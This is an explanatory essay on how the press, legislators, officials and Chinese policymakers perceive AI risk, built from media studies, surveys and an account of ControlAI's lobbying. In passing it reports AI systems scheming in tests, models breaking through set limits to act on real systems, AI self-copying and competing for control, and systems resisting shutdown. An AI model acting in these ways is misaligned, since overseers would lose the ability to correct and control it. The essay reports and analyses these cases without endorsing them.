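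*AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) examines 724 online articles from 26 African countries, all published between June 2022 and December 2023 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline. That period covers the first wave of public warnings about AI, and the paper's examples show how the articles treated two of those warnings.

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than a thousand people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. On 30 March the Ghanaian site Yen ran a story by the French news agency AFP under the headline "Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics". Many researchers objected to the letter, so AFP had good reason to report their views. But a Ghanaian who read only the headline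 would have learned that critics thought the letter was exaggerated, not what the signatories feared, and would probably have been unconcerned. Local outlets often print agency stories unchanged, so AFP probably chose this framing, not Yen.

News coverage preserved more of the second warning. On 2 May 2023 Zambia24 wrote of AI's "growing dangers", and Uganda's Nile Post reported that it could be "quite scary". Nkoala and colleagues don't identify the speaker, but Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had become news the day before, and he had told the BBC that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary". If these were his words, they reached Zambia and Uganda within about a day. A famous scientist leaving his job to speak freely makes a better story than a letter, which may be why the coverage kept the alarm.

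Nkoala and colleagues found stories that raised fears about job losses, deepfakes and extortion, but optimistic stories far outnumbered them. About 36% of the articles ran in technology sections, 19% in business sections and 6% on opinion pages. AFP wrote 15% of the sample, Reuters 6% and the technology site Research Snipers 13%, including a piece for Libya's Tripoli Post on AI in property market analysis. Another 9% were press releases.

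A study of African news coverage of AI concludes that Western authors dominate it, which is a stronger claim than its figures support. Western news organisations and journalists wrote 26% of the articles, while African journalists, news organisations and content creators wrote 29%. The sample also doesn't represent what Africans read. To keep South Africa and Nigeria from dominating it, the researchers took about 100 articles from each but all 146 from Uganda, so a Ugandan article was about 28 times as likely to be included as a South African one. The search found only four articles in Botswana and three in Sierra Leone over 19 months. The database surely missed some, but a warning can't spread far through a press that writes so little about AI.

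### How often the press mentions catastrophe

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the widest count of catastrophic warnings. It covers 42,853 English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out 16,312 articles that reported harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted the summaries into categories. Of these articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and 7.2% mentioned existential risks, which included extinction and loss of control.

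That is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything collected, and an average of seven per outlet in almost three years. But the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had found, and none behind paywalls.

Existential risk had its largest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Its share was 6.7% in North America, where most warnings begin, and smallest in Africa. The sample included no Latin American outlets. These regional gaps are less certain than they look. When two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand, the model's agreement with them scored only 0.60 out of 1, and it put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The model did better on existential risks than on some other categories, but a difference of two points could still come from sorting errors or from which outlets were free to read.

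The same researchers' study of six countries used a simpler set of categories, and the model matched human coders much better, scoring 0.90. For each country, the table shows the share of articles about AI harms that mentioned each kind of risk. An article could mention several kinds.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
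|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Of the six countries compared, India and Israel had the least press coverage of economic and social harm and the smallest shares of people mainly concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 survey. South Africa does not fit this pattern, because it had the most such coverage but less concern than the United States, Australia or Britain. The correlation across all six countries is about 0.48, which could easily be chance with so few countries.

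These counts give mixed support to the idea that shared news explains why worry is so common in rich English-speaking countries. In every region of the 27-country study, societal risks ranked first and legal risks second. Allaham and colleagues suggest that technology companies' influence and shared ideas about what makes news have made English-language coverage similar. That fits the explanation, but English-language papers in India and South Africa gave their readers a broadly similar mix, and Pew's surveys find much less worry in those countries.

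### Softened, shortened and turned to other uses

News coverage can carry a warning about AI into another language but lose the request that came with it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, so the idea of an enormous danger did reach Dutch and Portuguese readers. But all three also treated AI's arrival as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop. Readers who think the technology is inevitable will see that request as futile, and will more naturally ask how to live with AI. Three elite newspapers can't represent three countries, let alone the world's press, but their coverage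 was strikingly similar.

Mota found that rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main storylines in both North and South. Treating AI as a race changes the meaning of a warning, because a danger that would justify slowing down becomes a reason to make sure one's own side gets there first. A country with no frontier AI company is also a spectator, since its own caution would not change the result.

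Domestic politics can shape how news outlets describe the same AI risk. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets wrote about malicious use of AI more than others did, but often meant governments making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets worried about AI promoting extremists. When covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity. Existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets across the 27 countries, in 9.1% of their articles about harm compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. In Australia and its neighbours, the right-leaning share was 23.1%, though this figure is based on very few articles.

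Near-term harms need much less adaptation. *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (Ahmad, Arif and colleagues, 2026) examined how news media in 19 countries covered deepfakes in wartime. It found that the coverage described threats ranging from the political to the economic, and proposed solutions ranging from technical tools to education. A faked video of a president is a local story with a victim, a culprit and a possible response, all of which loss of control still lacks. Even in the United States, the home of frontier AI, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

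The most recent figures suggest that catastrophe became a less prominent AI risk in news coverage in the first half of 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 45 markets for CARMA, a media-monitoring and reputation consultancy. AI operating beyond human oversight had been the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it. Meanwhile, the positive share of coverage as a whole fell from 57% to 47%, and the negative share rose from 13% to 28%.

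Some of the change may come from the sample. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that CARMA's 2025 edition used 12,000 articles from 37 markets over a full year. Eight extra markets can't explain a 15-point rise in negative coverage unless their coverage was extremely negative, but the change in sample could more easily have affected the ranking of individual risks. The 2026 data also end in June, so they miss the September warnings, which could well have moved loss of control back up the ranking.

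### Company sources, specialists and press freedom

Three explanations for the differences between countries come up often, and researchers have examined them very unevenly.

The most direct evidence is for reliance on company sources. Reporters on deadline need someone to quote, and AI companies have press offices ready to respond. In CARMA's data, chief executives made up 30% of the leading groups of commentators and other senior executives 25%, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks. Chief executives also generated the most positive coverage. Vicsek and colleagues similarly found that articles had a more positive tone when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. That could be because companies shape the story, or because articles about product launches are positive anyway and don't require other sources.

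Coverage that quotes companies can still carry warnings. Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4% to 17% after it clashed with the American government over military uses of AI and export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned of catastrophic risks, became one of the most prominent voices in the press. A newsroom that depends on company sources will therefore pass on a warning when a company issues one, but is likely to miss warnings from people without a press office. None of these studies compared countries by how much their newsrooms rely on companies, so a link found within three American papers may explain little about why Ghana's coverage differs from Germany's.

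Specialist reporters could matter because they can judge a warning for themselves. A newsroom with an AI correspondent can ring the researcher, find a local scientist who disagrees and explain why a laboratory test matters, while one without will print the news agency's version or nothing. A contributor to CNTI (2025), published by the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation, describes newsrooms in the global South, particularly in Africa, as short of the money and training they need to keep up with AI. This concerns journalists' use of AI more than their reporting on it, but a newsroom that can't afford training is unlikely to employ a specialist. Specialists might not print more warnings, however, since they also know the sceptics. Testing their effect properly would require counting AI reporters in many countries and comparing their coverage, which none of the content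 analyses here did.

The effect of press freedom is the hardest to assess. Where a government controls the press and its plans depend on AI, editors have reason to leave out stories that make those plans look dangerous. Sanchis found that China's coverage put the least emphasis on high-impact risks and the most on AI as a transforming force. Coverage in the Middle East and Africa also treated the risks as low or medium in severity, while Europe's treated them as the most severe. Press freedom could explain this pattern, but other explanations fit equally well. The United Arab Emirates, for example, both restricts its press and invests heavily in AI, and either could account for its enthusiastic coverage. State control can also lead to more coverage of risks, since editors can take a warning in one of China's Party journals as a sign that the subject is now permitted.

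Direct comparisons of state-backed and private outlets are still very small. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) compared 44 stories from Qatar-funded Al Jazeera English, Singapore's state-owned CNA and the American broadcaster CNN. Only 10 came from Al Jazeera, and the sample is far too small to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of that week's news.

### Whether coverage changes opinion or follows it

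The public and the press rank the risks of AI in nearly the same order. CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets, with 300 or 400 in each, and asked which of eight risks they considered serious. The table compares their answers with each risk's share of the reasons for distrusting AI that appeared in news coverage.

| Risk | Share in news coverage | People who call it serious |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 20% | 45% |
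| Misinformation and deepfakes | 19% | 46% |
| Cybercrime and fraud | 18% | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 15% | 43% |
| AI beyond human oversight | 13% | 40% |
| Autonomous weapons | 8% | 36% |
| Bias and discrimination | 5% | 20% |
| Help with making dangerous materials | 1% | 22% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.93. Agenda-setting, the theory that the press decides which dangers people think about, would explain it. But editors could also be choosing stories they know will worry their readers, or something like a wave of AI-assisted fraud could be alarming both journalists and the victims. The last row suggests that people can consider a risk serious even when the press rarely covers it. Hardly any coverage mentioned AI helping to make biological or chemical weapons, yet 22% called it a serious risk when a pollster listed it.

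Timing is better evidence of cause, but the evidence is mixed. Worry in the United States and many other countries jumped between 2022 and 2023, as coverage grew. But ChatGPT arrived at the same time, and people could try it for themselves. In CARMA's data, signs of trust in AI fell from 35% to 26% in news coverage between 2025 and 2026, while the share of people who mainly felt trust rose by four or five points (the company gives two sets of figures). Sanchis suggests that people now judge AI more by using it than by reading about it, which is plausible but untested.

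A simple media effect doesn't explain partisan opinion in the United States either. Right-leaning outlets gave existential risk more space than left-leaning ones up to late 2024, yet fear of AI ending humanity then grew among liberals, not conservatives. Either left-leaning outlets changed their coverage afterwards, or partisans followed the views of politicians.

Evidence that coverage can change minds comes mainly from narrower studies. Choi (2024), cited by Nkoala and colleagues, found that people consider AI's risks more severe when a text places them in the near future rather than the distant future. *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, an allAfrica article by the same team, cites German research in which favourable coverage of different fuels improved people's opinion of them. These results make it likely that framing has some effect on readers, but they don't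 show how long the effect lasts or whether it is large enough to explain why Australians worry more than Indians.

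## What legislators and officials believe about AI risk

The opinions of legislators and officials are much harder to survey than the public's. A pollster can keep calling Australians until a thousand have answered, but a parliament has only a few hundred members, many of whom ignore questionnaires. Those who do answer questions about AI have probably thought about it more than the rest.

Legislators' and officials' public statements are a poor guide to what they believe about AI risk. A legislator who fears loss of control of AI may keep quiet so as not to look eccentric, an example of *preference falsification*, or giving a safe answer in place of one's real opinion. Another who has barely thought about the subject may warn of human extinction because worried constituents have been writing in. Confidential surveys avoid some of this, but few exist, and those that cover AI risk in any detail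 seem to come mainly from the United States and Britain. They don't show what officials think in Brazil, India or Nigeria, or in China, where officials rarely depart from the party line in public.

### Politicians before and after ChatGPT

In mid-2023, YouGov polled British members of Parliament (MPs) for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). The survey found that 44% felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society.

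Surveys of local officials in the US provide better evidence of change over time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and of 504 asked the same questions a year later. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. By 2023, 22% expected it to be good and 55% bad. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the second survey overlapped with the release of the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, so either could have caused the change. The American public also grew more worried over this period, so the officials were probably reacting to the same events as their voters.

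The harms that most of them expected by 2050 were familiar ones. For example, 83% foresaw more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% among all the officials, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Support was still higher among Democrats, at 84%, even though the two parties expected much the same harms. A vote against an AI bill is therefore weak evidence that a politician isn't worried about AI, because people with the same fears can disagree about what government should do. Many of the officials may not have had a settled view. Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they probably wouldn't have to in the next few years.

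### A survey of national security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a more recent survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, which asked directly about catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran the survey in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that helped pay for it. The campaign group had an interest in a worrying result, but IST says the authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

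IST sent 350 survey invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in interviews. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. People with these backgrounds seldom answer surveys. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute as saying that her organisation had found them very difficult to reach.

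These officials aren't typical, though, because more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI may also have been readier to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. A larger sample recruited in the same way would be just as lopsided, although the report's foreword presents the sample's size as a protection against bias. If 26% of participants held some alarming view but only 10% of the 239 invitees who didn't take part shared it, the share among all 350 invitees would be 15%.

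| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said 10% or more; most gave lower figures |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said less than 1% |
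| Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe in return for leading in AI | 35% said less than 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

Respondents thought loss of control was much more likely than catastrophe. They may expect people to regain control before much harm is done, or they may have taken "outside human control" to include a single program briefly escaping its restrictions. After the survey, in July and August 2026, several reports emerged of similar incidents, in which AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems.

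IST's headline result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, but this covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit. The percentages work out at 25 people who put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 who put it in the same range and 22 who put it in a lower one. The foreword calls the 61% "a majority of respondents", but those 34 people are only 31% of all respondents, and some of the nine may think the risk is just below their limit. At the launch, Mariami Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control within ten years", but about half of them put the chance at one in three or less.

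These practitioners seem to consider extinction far less likely than the public does. Most put the probability below 1%, whereas 27% of American voters in The Argument's poll thought it likely. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since people more readily consider very small numbers when choosing from a list of percentages than when asked whether something is "likely".

Catastrophe doesn't dominate their view of AI either. When IST asked them for the top three threats AI poses to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation and 39% people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Asked whether to favour speed or safety in developing AI, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a lead for safety of three or four people. But only 10% wanted to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly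 what the leading companies are trying to build.

Many respondents complained that their colleagues didn't grasp how fast AI was improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, officials who didn't take the survey are probably less concerned than those who did. At least one respondent, however, thought that leaders had dwelt on the risks so much that they were holding back innovation.

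### How a British legislator hears of the risk

None of these surveys shows how politicians come to believe that AI could be catastrophic. The best-documented case comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligence and has been briefing legislators since late 2024.

ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament, so its staff repeatedly emailed members of all parties until some replied. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the 45-minute meetings that followed, most of which García Martínez led with a colleague.

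She opens by handing the legislator the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and waits while they read the list of signatories ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). If she began by claiming that AI could kill everyone, the legislator would ask how, and she doubts that an adviser from a campaign group has the authority to convince them. She then explains that the signatories are worried because developers don't really understand how the systems they train work, and because researchers have caught some of these systems scheming in tests. She compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them.

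She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep. They take press coverage as a sign that their voters might care. Some warnings in the news therefore reach politicians through a campaigner, months after publication.

Finally, García Martínez asks the legislator to support a public statement, which she quotes in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed this text to some MPs and staff, they said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

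### What had kept lawmakers from the subject

Lack of time was the main obstacle. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mostly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, have none. García Martínez judged that 80% to 85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, largely from using chatbots for small tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". People who know AI only through such tasks are likely to find it hard to take talk of human extinction seriously.

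Others saw a danger but didn't know what to do about it. Some said that if governments couldn't even remove videos of suicides from the internet, they had little hope of managing something as powerful as AI. One legislator interrupted a briefing to ask what they personally could do, since otherwise they would just go home "very aware". Another assumed a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. Some suspected that heads of AI companies were exaggerating to attract investors.

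Hardly any of these reasons is a considered rejection of the argument about loss of control. Perhaps few of the legislators had heard the argument before. But some may have found it silly and been too polite to say so, and García Martínez warns against taking a friendly reception as agreement.

Campaigners have found that some offices in Washington also lack basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress unaware that people can't simply read how a language model works, and an office director who wanted help explaining what a data centre is.

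### How many were briefed and how many signed

The table shows how far the campaign had got in each country. The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual 2026), a retrospective by the person who runs ControlAI's work in Canada. The German figure comes from Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI. The British and American figures come from an evaluation that lgonza co-wrote for the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site.

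| Country | Date | Briefings | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | May 2026 | More than 160 meetings | 125 legislators |
| Canada | November 2026 | More than 135 legislators | More than 40 |
| United States | May 2026 | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices | – |
| Germany | March 2026 | Part of a joint total with Canada of more than 100 legislators | – |

One person has briefed nearly a third of Canada's parliament since July 2025. In the United States, the campaign has mostly reached staff. ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff", but only 18 of those briefed by May were members.

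In Britain, about one in three of the first 70 or so legislators signed. By May 2026 the campaign put the rate at 48.5%, excluding those who signed by email or before their meeting began. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with one legislator, no more than about 78 of the roughly 125 signatories signed after a briefing, and the other 47 or so signed without one.

García Martínez's account of the campaign's growth may explain this. The first ten supporters were hard to find, and the next 30 or 40 joined steadily through briefings. Then supporters began introducing their colleagues, constituents wrote in, and signatures came faster. Some of the later signatories may have been worried all along and waited until it was safe to say so. Others may just have trusted a colleague, in which case their signatures are weaker evidence of their own beliefs than the early ones are.

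The EA Forum evaluation isn't an independent check on these numbers. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with the campaign. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, and their comparison with eight other British campaigns is useful.

According to one comparison of campaigns, ControlAI recruits parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. It gained 94 a year, compared with 45 a year for Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature and won over 246 in about five and a half years. But ControlAI's 125 supporters include 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the other 93 are split almost equally between MPs and members of the House of Lords. Counting only MPs, the two campaigns each gained about 35 a year. The People's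 Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained 87 MPs in 12 months. Still, climate change and Europe were already major political subjects, while superintelligence was new to most of Parliament, so keeping pace with Zero Hour is impressive.

ControlAI's success rate is weak evidence about Parliament as a whole, because it covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting. By February 2026, García Martínez had briefed fewer than one in ten MPs.

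### What a signature shows

The British statement commits its signatories to less than ControlAI suggests. García Martínez says that people who sign it acknowledge the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. But the sentence about extinction only reports what scientists and company heads have said, and it is accurate even if they are wrong. The warning about superintelligent systems describes what such systems would do if they existed, so even someone who thinks nobody will ever build one could honestly sign. The statement also asks the government to regulate, as the government has already promised to do.

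Signing still carried some risk to a politician's reputation, especially for the first few, since even sympathetic colleagues expected the word "extinction" to put people off. Most signatories therefore probably take the danger seriously. It is unclear how seriously, because signing takes a minute and nobody has asked them how they rank AI against issues such as housing or hospitals.

MPs' later actions are a better guide than their signatures to how much AI risk matters to them. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza, 11 MPs co-sponsored it, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement by May were co-sponsors, though others might have backed the amendment in a vote.

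In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which goes much further than regulation. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is about three quarters as many as had signed the earlier statement at Westminster. Support therefore seems to have held up well when the campaign asked for more, unless many of the 70 had not signed the earlier statement.

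This too was a fairly easy commitment to make. The government had said it opposed the bill, which ControlAI drafted and Sobel introduced as an individual member. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. When a bill has little chance of passing, a Labour MP can support it without doing the government much harm. Voting against the party's instructions on a bill that might pass would be a much harder test, which ControlAI's supporters have not yet faced.

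The campaign has also had little access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. This doesn't show that the industry got its way, since ministers meet companies for many good reasons. But it does mean that the campaign's signature count mostly reflects the opinions of backbenchers, MPs who hold no government post.

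### Debates in the Lords and hearings in Canada

Members of the House of Lords raised the threat from superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. García Martínez reports that members also repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban.

Some of the arguments in a Lords debate originated among specialists. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, lovkush's account of the debate, includes the argument that an AI system might improve itself faster than people could intervene. It also covers instrumental convergence, the theory of why a system might resist shutdown. Few politicians outside the AI hubs would have known this theory a few years earlier.

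Members of the Lords face no elections, so they have less reason than MPs to say what voters want to hear. Their speeches are probably better evidence of what they believe, but a poor guide to what government will do, because the Commons can usually override the Lords. Members who choose to speak in a debate on superintelligence are also likely to be the ones who care about it.

Hearings are weaker evidence of what legislators believe, because legislators hold them to hear other people's views. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, questioned both Ethan Mollick, a business professor best known for writing about practical uses of AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. Inviting them did not commit the committee to either witness's view.

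Canada's parliament has held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Andrea credits to ControlAI's work. The witnesses he names include two people from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Other witnesses testified too, but legislators clearly heard a detailed case for alarm from people who make it professionally. The Future of Life Institute also helped pay for IST's survey, so a few organisations are both persuading politicians that AI is dangerous and producing much of the evidence about what politicians think.

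### What politicians say about extinction

According to lgonza, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI started. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, later found that 42 of the 100 senators in the next Congress and 120 of the 435 House members had said something that took catastrophic risk seriously.

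Amram had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, collect and grade the statements. He then checked the results for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less reliable. Even perfect grading would leave the politicians' motives unclear. Chris Van Hollen, who gets the top grade, was challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats at the time, and liberal voters had become much more worried about AI ending humanity. He may be sincere, but he also had good political reasons to speak up. It is just as hard to tell what politicians who have said nothing think, since they may be unconcerned, undecided or cautious.

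Statements are also weak evidence of salience. Few of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April 2026 expected AI to matter much to voters. In November, ethanelasky still described the AI safety bills before Congress as "low salience and low polarization" in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026), and hoped this would leave room to improve them.

Even a minister's strongest warnings about AI may not predict policy. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs". García Martínez quotes the speech to legislators as proof that the government shares the concern. But in September 2026, under a new prime minister, the government called a ban on superintelligence the wrong approach. Kyle may well have meant what he said, since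 a government can fear losing control of AI but prefer other ways to prevent it.

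## How China's leadership and public treat AI risk

Researchers have to infer the Chinese leadership's views on AI risk from official texts, because no pollster surveys Chinese officials about AI the way YouGov surveys British MPs. The language of these texts has become noticeably more alarmed since 2024.

### How a concern becomes policy in a one-party state

In Britain, ControlAI could email MPs until some replied. China has no opposition to recruit and no backbenchers free to sign a campaigner's statement, so a new concern needs the attention of a few dozen people at the top of the Party. Scientists and advisers usually bring it to these leaders. If the leaders take it up, it appears as a phrase in a speech or Party document, and ministries and standards bodies then work out what the phrase requires. The steps don't always come in that order, and outsiders see only some of them.

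Chinese scientists set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Britain's AI safety institute, partly for this purpose. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation. Some scientists also reach officials through the Party's press. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper ran *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"; People's Daily, 2026), a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. The article's publication suggests that the Party allows public discussion of the subject.

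Experts meet the leadership most visibly at study sessions of the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who run the Party. According to the translator's notes to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), these sessions take place roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on a single subject, the members discuss it, and Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, gives a speech. The official news agency then publishes a summary, from which civil servants and companies learn what Xi wants.

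### Half a sentence in 2024

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years, and issued a long decision on subjects ranging from pensions to the army. AI safety gets half a sentence, in which the committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (official English text of the decision, 2024). The promise is in the chapter on national security, in an article that also deals with disasters, workplace accidents and food. Another article places generative AI, which produces text and images, under the management of the internet and online opinion, but neither article names a particular danger from AI.

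*100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a guide for Party members from the Party publishers Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, gives a slightly fuller explanation. It says China should avoid the old mistake of developing first and regulating later, and should give up growth "at the expense of safety".

Seven weeks after the decision came out, a technical committee described the risks far more specifically in the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee writes cybersecurity standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), the committee could not rule out that AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. This came at the end of a long list of risks that included crime, leaked state secrets, foreign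 interference with China's supply chains and threats to "ideological security".

The framework is not binding, and China Media Project likens it to a wishlist. The regulator had also done little to enforce an earlier rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated video. Still, loss of control appeared in an official Chinese document by September 2024, so the warnings of 2026 were less sudden than they seemed to many foreigners.

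### What Xi told the Politburo

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xinhua's report gives six paragraphs to the speech he made after the session's lecture, and these remarks fill one of them. Most of the rest is about chips, software, research and industry.

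Specialists disagreed about how much the warning meant. *Forum* (Webster and Loke) collects short comments on the session. In it, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a summary. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed. Xi did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The invited lecturer was an older specialist in computer vision.

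Both views are probably right. Xi said more about AI risk than in 2018 but named no specific danger. Wagner and Zhou say it is plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed the dangers of frontier AI.

The speech is better evidence that advisers' ideas reach the leadership. Scott Singer, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, noted in the same collection that Xi called AI a global "public good", a term an international group of scientists had used in a 2024 statement from Venice. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, found that Xi's safety language resembled documents China's new safety association had handed out at a summit in Paris. However, stock phrases spread easily, and outsiders don't know who drafted the speech.

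Xi came closer to addressing loss of control in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes him telling the World AI Conference that China must "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control".

### What *anquan* covers

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents, and "security" means protection from enemies.

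*Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators disagree on how to render it in the plenum's half-sentence on AI. In one sentence, the official English version translates it as "security" in "cybersecurity" and as "safety" in "the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) instead has an "AI security supervision system", which sounds as if it concerns espionage. The English version of the Party study guide even calls Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley an "AI Security Summit". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to show that its priorities had changed, Chinese newspapers could have kept the same name for it, since *anquan* covers both words.

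In Chinese documents, "AI safety" (*anquan*) can refer to protection against hacking, data leaks, banned political content or all of these, though English readers may take it to mean keeping machines under human control. Counting how often Chinese and American officials mention AI safety would therefore tend to exaggerate Chinese fear of catastrophe. Polls have the same problem, because a respondent who worries about the *anquan* of AI may be thinking of her bank account. It is safer to compare the particular harms that people mention.

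### Official warnings in autumn 2026

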